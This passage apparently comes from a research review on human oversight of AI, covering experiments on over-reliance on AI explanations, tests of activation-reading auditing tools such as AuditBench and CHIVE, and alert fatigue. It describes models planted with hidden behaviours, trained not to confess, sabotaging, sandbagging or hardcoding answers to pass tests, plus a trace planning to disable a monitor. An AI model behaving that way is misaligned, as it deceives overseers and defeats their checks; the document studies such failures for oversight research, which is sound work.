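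On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, however, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time. People have the most to contribute there, so the main comparison covers these sentences. It had ten groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Three of the groups show the pattern:

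| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but made people much worse at catching its mistakes. A verdict with a confidence score also caused clear over-reliance, even without the reasoning. On-screen warnings that the AI could be misleading did not prevent this. In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

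Only the quotations group was clearly more accurate overall than the group without help, and that result needs some caution because it was one of nine such comparisons. Even if none of the aids worked, there would be up to a one-in-five chance that at least one aided group would differ this much from the unaided group. The difference in overall accuracy between quotations alone and quotations with reasoning and verdicts could also be due to chance, but the over-reliance is much less likely to be due to chance.

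As with forced reflection, the best choice depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences and the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, people would be more accurate overall with reasoning and verdicts added to the quotations than with quotations alone. They would still miss more of the AI's mistakes.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

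Jain and colleagues also tested routing, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. The AI kept 1,638 sentences and judged roughly 92% of them correctly. Several people judged each of the other 280 without help, and their majority view was right 71.3% of the time. Routing gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

In a further round, 264 people judged the doubtful sentences with search results and quotations. Their majority view was right for 84.5% of these sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. People with quotations were still less accurate than the AI across all the sentences, so they improved the result only because routing gave them the cases the AI handled badly. Routing helps only if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same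 sentences they used to measure the result, so the benefit might be slightly smaller on new ones.

Practice may account for much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the round with quotations took place later and was open to people who had already practised in earlier rounds. In a third wave, with an average of 471 people per group, those without help judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. With routing, the system reached 90.3% using their majority view, and only 90.5% when quotations were added.

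Among these practised raters, quotations no longer clearly helped. The fullest display, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This is probably because the raters had become much better than the AI at judging these sentences, so following its verdicts more often meant abandoning a correct judgement. Overseers who approve agent actions every day will also gain practice, so a company should repeat its test after they have used the tool for some time.

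### When people can't check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who, unlike the fact-checkers who could search the web, had little chance of checking an answer. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model whose full reasoning trace is public.

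Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. In the results, recall is the share of right answers that people accepted.

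| What people saw with the problem | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, although people were just as accurate with the reasoning trace. They describe traces and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative.

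People were poor judges of which traces helped them. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but the share they judged correctly was lower when they found it helpful (55.8% against 66.7%). They may have found a trace helpful because it read smoothly, whether or not it led to the right answer. Confused traces may have helped people reject wrong answers, since most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong.

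### Overlooking a flaw in the reasoning

A reasoning trace can help an overseer catch a mistake only if the overseer notices what is wrong with the trace. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?* Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. People then reported whether they saw an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

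| Planted flaw | People who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who noticed a planted flaw in the reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as people shown reasoning with no planted flaw. This shows that seeing flawed reasoning offers little protection to an overseer who doesn't notice what is wrong with it. It doesn't prove that missing a flaw keeps trust high, because trusting people may read less carefully.

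Confident wording, such as "definitely", reduced the share of cases in which people reported errors from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5%, but it hardly changed their trust. Missing steps, the flaw people noticed least, were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models. Overseers at work would probably notice even fewer errors, since nobody would ask them after each case whether the reasoning contained one.

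Moral questions make it hard to establish that a verdict is wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used arithmetic, logic and factual questions instead, and planted errors in reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 had presented in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, the 50 participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound examples. With a plan followed by its execution, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan. The percentages are uncertain because there were at most 50 judgements per format.

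### An explanation as a cheaper check

The main account of these mixed results is *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify.

Their clearest example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. Even a drawing of 90% of the route would save most of the work. The check can only confirm the AI's answer, because a faulty route doesn't prove that no other route exists. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the person needs to see the shortest route to each exit, not just a route to the one the AI chose.

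The same kind of explanation can therefore be useful for some questions and not others. A highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted words of praise aren't enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. No explanation can fully verify a prediction such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

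Fok and Weld compared this account with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation made the answer checkable in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people shown just the AI's answer and a confidence score also did better. This pattern is striking, but the researchers classified the explanations when the results were already known. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how checkable each explanation is before anyone runs the experiment.

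### How well the account fits

The account explains why quotations helped the DeepMind raters, and why they stopped helping once people had become good at checking sentences themselves. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as people who had the whole article, and they were faster. People who saw an AI's explanation were also fast, but missed more errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so this was mainly a test of one-sided arguments. Some results also suggested that the whole article was safer for complicated answers, perhaps because three paragraphs can leave out something important.

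An explanation may do less harm if people use the evidence next to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Warren and colleagues in which participants could click to open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% of them opened both every time. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the passages to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

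Students who are good at mathematics need little help to check an answer. For *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge a model's answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. The researchers then tested ways of improving justifications, using other language models as judges. Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help, but adding outside information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, did. This fits the idea that justifications help when they give judges information they lack, although AI judges may not respond to justifications as people do.

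Written explanations helped most on logic questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered questions from the LSAT, a US law-school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Explanations from a language model raised the share of the AI's right answers that people accepted from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of its mistakes that they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. Written explanations had no such benefit on visual puzzles. A reader can check a verbal argument against the text of a question line by line, but it is harder to check a description of shapes against a picture.

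Even so, easier checking can't be the full explanation. Explanations by human experts should also have made the logic questions easier to check, but people who saw them were only 55.5% accurate. That experiment had just 20 people in each group, so it needs repeating with a larger sample. The DeepMind results are a more serious problem for this explanation. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts had the same quotations as those who saw quotations alone, so they could check just as easily, but they still over-relied on the AI.

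One way to extend the account is to include a person's reasons for checking at all. Suppose a check always reveals a mistake. It is worth making if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, as the overseer sees it, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of the check. If a check takes two minutes and a wrong approval costs an hour of repairs, a developer should check whenever *p* is above 1 in 30. Evidence that cuts the check to 30 seconds lowers this threshold to 1 in 120. But a confident verdict or a fluent argument can also lower *p*. If it convinces the developer that the chance of a mistake is only 1 in 200, the developer won't look at the evidence, however convenient it is.

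People seem to save their effort in this way. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to predict which students would drop out of university, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of people missed it. The AI had agreed with their first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. An overseer who shares the AI's mistaken belief is therefore less likely to read an explanation that could correct it.

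Researchers can't tell from time alone whether a tool makes checking easier. In the DeepMind experiments, every aid, including the quotations, increased the time people spent on each sentence. People may have checked more because each check was easier, or they may just have had more to read. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by recording which sources people open and how long they spend on each.

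### Arguments on both sides

A two-sided explanation gives the overseer a reason to doubt the answer as well as a reason to accept it. In the inequality, this should keep *p* from falling too far. It can also make checking easier by pointing to a step that may be wrong. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the benefit was largest for problems that people thought they might be able to solve with more time. Accuracy on these was 64.0% with arguments on both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. A good objection may mainly help people who can partly check the answer themselves.

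The DeepMind experiments were less encouraging. One of the ten groups saw a debate, with one complete case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These people did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, the lowest of any group. The debate made no clear difference either when the AI was right or when it was wrong, so people may have ignored it. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

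These results are compatible, because the tasks, the people and the length of the text all differed. They suggest that an objection should be short and specific. For a request to delete a folder, the objection "the nightly backup script still reads from this folder" is useful because the developer can open the script and check. A general paragraph about the risks of deletion gives the developer nothing to check, and will soon become familiar enough to skip.

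### Which displays to compare

A study of a coding agent could randomly assign developers to see the request alone, the request with evidence, or the request with the same evidence plus the agent's argument and verdict. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the argument and verdict improve developers' decisions or merely discourage checking. If the budget allows, another group could see the evidence with the strongest objection to the request.

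The evidence should come from a source that the agent can't alter. In the DeepMind experiments, a program confirmed that every quotation matched the text returned by the search. For a coding agent, ordinary software could list the references to the folder directly from the code. If the agent writes the list, the developer has to trust the agent in order to check it. Even accurate evidence can mislead if the agent chooses which parts to show, so some test cases should leave the most important file out of the selection.

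### Explanations as a view of the model's reasoning

The more familiar hope is that explanations help by revealing how a model reached its answer, which Palod and colleagues' experiment partly tests. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote arguments for R1's answers after R1 had finished, so the arguments could not have shown how R1 reached them. People accepted right answers about as often with these arguments as with R1's own trace, and the same was true of wrong answers. They also rated the arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often than the trace (83.0%, against 56.5%). So people can feel strongly that they are seeing a model's reasoning when they are shown none of it.

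When a person is judging a single answer, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, less important than whether the person can use it to check the answer. For example, a mathematician may guess a result by intuition and prove it later. The proof doesn't describe how the mathematician found the result, but a reader can still use it to confirm that the result is correct. Conversely, a complete list of the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but too long for anyone to use as a check.

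They limit this argument to decisions about individual answers, not auditing or debugging. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal is asking about the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation is of little use, however well it supports the answer. A developer may also need to judge the model itself when an agent's code is correct but its trace reveals a plan to switch off a monitoring tool. Traces are becoming less dependable as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

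## Testing tools that read a model's internal activations

An auditor who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can look at its activations instead. AI companies already do this before they release a model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers used natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

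Nobody knows for certain what caused such behaviour, so researchers test the tools on cases with known answers. The investigators in these tests have mostly been AI agents, not people.

### AI agents as stand-in investigators

In a typical experiment, an AI agent questions a target model, uses whatever tool the researchers provide and reports any suspected problems. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which introduced Anthropic's own agents in 2025, explains that human audits take time and are hard to validate. An agent can also repeat an audit with a different tool and no memory of the last attempt, which a person who has already learned the model's secret can't do.

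This work resembles laboratory research before a trial in patients. Drug developers test many compounds on cells and animals, drop the ones that fail and study how the others work. But they still need trials in patients to find out whether a drug makes anyone better. Experiments with agents often use an agent in place of a human auditor and a model with a planted fault in place of one with a natural fault. Researchers call the models with planted faults "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same comparison for the simplified copies that researchers build to trace a model's computation. It warns that people often question the similarity between substitute and original but seldom test it.

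Tests with agents can show whether a tool's output contains information that an investigator could use, and which of ten versions of the tool works best for agents. They can't show whether a person would open the tool, understand the output or have time to read it. People could do worse than agents, which can read thousands of descriptions of activations without getting bored. They could also do better, because a human auditor may know something about the training data that makes one odd description meaningful.

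The direct evidence that AI can stand in for people here is narrow. In *C²R* (2026), three human annotators predicted whether particular entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would be active on particular texts. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the same answer as the humans 97.3% of the time, and scores based on its answers correlated at 0.74 with scores based on theirs. An audit involves many more decisions, including what to ask next and when to stop.

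### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of auditing tools. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. The models rarely disclose their hidden behaviour when asked directly.

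The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work, it gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The agent audited every model 16 times in each of 13 conditions, for a total of 11,648 audits. A human auditor completing one audit per working day would need about 50 years to do the same number.

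| Tool, in addition to chat | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with inputs from a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. When the agent had to write the openings itself, text completion was no better than chat alone.

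Five of the tools work on activations. Three of them only read activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows which words the model would favour if it had to answer partway through its computation. The other two steer the model, meaning that they change its activations while it answers. The average effect of all five depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how strongly they had trained the model not to confess:

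| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing it | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing it | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Results varied widely between the tools in these averages. On the models in the first row, steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points better than chat alone. Activation oracles and the other form of steering did best overall, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. Even in the first row, no activation tool matched the best prompting tool, which found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits.

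Each tool's overall success rate comes from 896 audits, 64 for each of 14 behaviours. The audits are not independent tests, because success depends partly on the behaviour. With chat alone, agents found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. More audits of the same 14 behaviours would measure success on them more precisely, but would not show how well a tool works on other behaviours.

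The scoring is also more lenient than a real audit, where an auditor who reports ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, creates a lot of useless work for colleagues. Because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the success rate can't measure how often a tool would lead investigators to report a problem in a sound model.

### Evidence that doesn't help

Some tools produced accurate evidence about a hidden behaviour, yet agents with those tools did no better than agents without them. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons: agents made little use of a tool, its noise distracted them, or they failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.

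One problem with text completion was that agents never tried it in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. They also made poor use of a tool that let them write the opening words of the target's answer, often choosing words the target would probably have used anyway. The second AI model helped because it produced varied inputs, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

Noise was most harmful when it looked like a finding. Some agents could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in risky scenarios. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these readers used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri. With the summaries, success on deference to users rose from 17 to 41 of 64 audits, but success on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty caused a similar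 problem, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agents' behaviour resembles automation bias in people.

Even with good evidence, an agent may not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder gave agents a strong clue by revealing activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

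The same tool helped when the clue suggested an obvious question. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever someone mentioned specific legislation. Agents with chat alone discovered this in 1 of 16 audits of one version of the model. With the sparse autoencoder, they saw entries about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 audits. With an activation oracle, they succeeded in 14 of 16.

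Researchers who test such tools on people could record each of these steps. They could log whether auditors opened the tool, have independent judges decide whether its output contained relevant evidence, and ask auditors to write down each suspicion as it occurs to them. If a tool fails, the records would show whether it needs better output, a better interface or better-trained users.

Quick tests of a tool's output are therefore only surrogate endpoints. Some of the tools that failed to help Sheshadri and colleagues' agents had done well when tested alone. Standard quality scores for sparse autoencoders are even less directly connected to an auditor's decision. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using two of these scores, partly because they can fall as an autoencoder is trained longer. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders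 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and concluded that showing an entry has a clear meaning and showing it is useful for a task require separate evidence. Natural-language autoencoders have the same problem. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training kept improving the rebuilt activations but worsened some scores on auditing tasks.

### Predicting what an edit would change

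Researchers planted the behaviours in AuditBench. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested activation-reading tools on model behaviours that nobody had planted. They built CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviours and investigates their causes by editing prompts.

In one example, a user asked Gemma, an open Google model, to explain code containing a function with two inputs, max and min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, usually treating max as the upper limit. An investigating agent then renamed the inputs a and b and changed nothing else. Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers after that, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

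CHIVE turns such experiments into true and false claims. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labelled a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. They discarded results in between, so chance variation among the 30 answers was unlikely to produce a wrong label. The false claims are plausible, because each comes from an idea that the investigating agent chose to test.

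The researchers also removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose effect didn't recur in a second test, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. The labels don't depend on anyone's theory of why the model behaved as it did, although an AI classifier counted how many answers showed the behaviour.

Another AI model, the predictor, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The score in the table is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

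| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved predictions over the conversation alone, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result held for a second target model, for the full set of claims before filtering, and for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Allowing two or ten requests instead of five made no difference, nor did showing more or fewer activations per request. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

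The team had good reason to want a better result, since Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and Ong was one of the lead developers of the natural-language autoencoder. As with clinical software, a negative result from a tool's own developers is more convincing than a positive one.

### Why the tools didn't help the predictors

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The tool made Opus less likely to predict an effect, but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

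The main reason seems to be that the tools' outputs almost never include an explicit statement of what caused what. An AI judge examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found such a statement for only three (0.6%). The share was only 1.2% even when the judge checked every position in the conversations, so the problem was not just that Opus had looked in the wrong places.

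Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But they mostly repeated what the predictor could already work out from the conversation, and adding them to its prediction raised the score by only 0.001.

A clue can also point to the wrong cause. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor was right before it saw the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions, but these described famous streamers, so it wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a famous name and that changing the default would have no effect.

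Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they tried to tell from activations whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their improvements to the natural-language autoencoder raised scores on most tasks but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done if the prompt had been different. Karvonen and colleagues leave open two other possibilities. The information may be there but current tools don't extract it, or finding it may require access to the model's weights or a trace of its whole computation.

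### Limits of the test

Predicting what an edit does has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can use the model can try the edit and see. Karvonen and colleagues treat this prediction test as a stand-in for questions that can't be settled by trying something out, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. They reason that a tool deserves less trust on those questions if it fails on ones whose answers can be checked.

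The predictors were not allowed to edit the prompt or change the model's activations. This rule was necessary because either intervention would have given them the answer, or something close to it. But real auditors can use a tool to form a suspicion and then test it, as the agents did when they discovered the scepticism about AI regulation. A tool that suggests good experiments could therefore help an auditor and still show no benefit in CHIVE. The result also doesn't apply to steering, because the rule excluded it.

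Supporters of these tools often argue that they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four discoveries reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. In 74 of 80 attempts, the cause was among the first three guesses.

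This suggests that a good language model can often propose a cause without seeing any activations. However, there were only four discoveries, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. Auditors also need to notice the strange behaviour first, and a tool that scans thousands of conversations could help with that.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours may be easier to detect because they can leave unusual content in a model's activations. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word may show up in its activations when nobody has mentioned it, so an investigator can look for anything that doesn't belong in the conversation. But Gemma misread the code because of the names max and min, which were already visible in the code. An investigator who found those names in the activations would not have learned from this that they caused the mistake.

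The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how well tools detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They planted each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Techniques that read or steer activations still worked much better on some versions than on others. No planting method consistently made quirks easiest to detect, though quirks from more realistic training were often harder to find. A tool's success on one set of planted faults may therefore partly reflect how the researchers made them.

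Some tools helped in AuditBench and none helped in CHIVE, but the difference between planted and natural behaviours can't fully explain this. AuditBench agents had to discover an unknown behaviour and could question the model, while CHIVE predictors had to judge a stated cause without questioning the model. The AuditBench agent was also a much weaker model than the CHIVE predictors. An experiment could separate these influences by giving the same investigators both planted and natural behaviours, and letting a randomly chosen half of the investigators run follow-up tests.

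How much a tool helps depends on the investigator's own ability, because it can only add what the investigator has not already worked out. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B, a small model, guess facts such as the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by reading the essay, which left less for the descriptions to add. People might gain more from a tool than Opus does if they overlook clues in a long conversation, or less if they find the tool's output confusing.

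### What studies with people have found

Older experiments tested whether attributions help people notice that a model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that often accompanies the right answer but is not a good reason for it. In one, Jabbour's study of hospital clinicians, heat maps that should have exposed such a cue did not prevent most of the harm from biased ratings.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites other research showing that users often assume a highlighted area influenced the model when it did not, and that machine-learning practitioners trust attribution tools more than they should. Some heat maps look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything. An attribution can therefore suggest a cue that the model did not use, as well as miss one that it did.

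The few studies of people using activation-reading tools are small and have not measured oversight. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders used a tool to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic. They had 30 minutes to look for entries linked to the model's predictions and mistakes. They liked being able to rank entries by how often the model was wrong when each was active.

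The students also ran into problems that an auditor would face. The tool showed only short extracts, so they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. Some entries had no clear meaning, and others didn't respond as expected when students typed in test sentences. The study was useful for improving the interface, but it had no comparison group and didn't score the students' conclusions, so it can't show whether the tool helped anyone understand the model.

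Lincroft and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, but it tested what people learned about language models in general. They assigned 61 people without AI training to one of two teaching tools. One, PatchLens, lets users see activations through the logit lens and move an activation from one prompt to another. For example, a user can take an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, put it into a sentence about the Colosseum and watch the model's answer change from Rome to Paris. The other tool explains how a language model is built.

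PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers out of 13, compared with 8.7 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more). Both groups gave their own understanding similar ratings, so researchers should not use people's confidence to judge what they have learned from such a tool.

In an earlier workshop for the same project, thirteen philosophy students tried the logit lens on prompts of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting but, much like the agents that couldn't turn evidence into a hypothesis, they struggled to design experiments that would show whether it was a general pattern.

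*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues) describes the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 auditing game, in which a human team with access to the models' internals classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase. Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) paired a person with an auditing agent to examine five other models. Together they identified all three that had learned to sabotage the company and cleared the two harmless ones. This test was easier because these three models had not learned to hide what they were doing.

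Results like these can't show what an activation-reading tool contributes unless similar auditors examine the same models without it. No one appears to have published a randomised trial comparing what human auditors find with such a tool to what others find without it.

### A first trial with human auditors

Researchers could run a simple trial with the CHIVE claims, which are public and come with tested answers. Participants would read a conversation and estimate whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. A randomly chosen half would also see the output of a natural-language autoencoder, and both groups would have the same time per claim. The trial would show whether this output helps people even though it did not help Opus, and researchers would not need to train a special model.

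A second trial could let auditors question models freely and follow up on their suspicions. Some of the models should have no planted fault, and auditors should name one main suspicion instead of ten, so that false accusations count against a tool. Both groups of auditors should have the best prompting tool available. Prompting tools beat the activation tools in AuditBench, so a company needs to know what an activation tool adds to good prompting, not just to ordinary chat.

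Researchers should also give the same cases and tools to AI agents. If the tools that help agents most also help people most, researchers can use agents' results to choose which tools to test in human trials. Checking this requires several tools, including some that did not help agents, because agents and people could both benefit from a single tool by coincidence.

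## Reproducing the workload: alert fatigue and repeated approvals

Many experiments on explanations are short. The clinicians in Jabbour's study judged eight patients each, and the participants in Palod and colleagues' study judged eight answers each. A developer supervising a coding agent may have to approve dozens or even hundreds of actions in a day. Someone who reads eight explanations carefully may have stopped reading them by the two-hundredth.

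Alert fatigue is the decline in attention as warnings or approval requests multiply. Much of the research on it concerns software that warns doctors about drugs, although only 17 of the 122 trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled considered alert fatigue.

### Overload and false alarms

Alert fatigue has two main explanations. One is overload, where people get more alerts than they have time to think about. The other is that people learn that most alerts are false or irrelevant, and stop reading them. Fewer cases or more time would help an overloaded overseer, but one who has learned to ignore alerts needs a monitor that is right more often.

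Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for signs of both in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. In a year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and almost 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the warnings.

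Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, so the number of reminders per visit seems to matter more than total workload.

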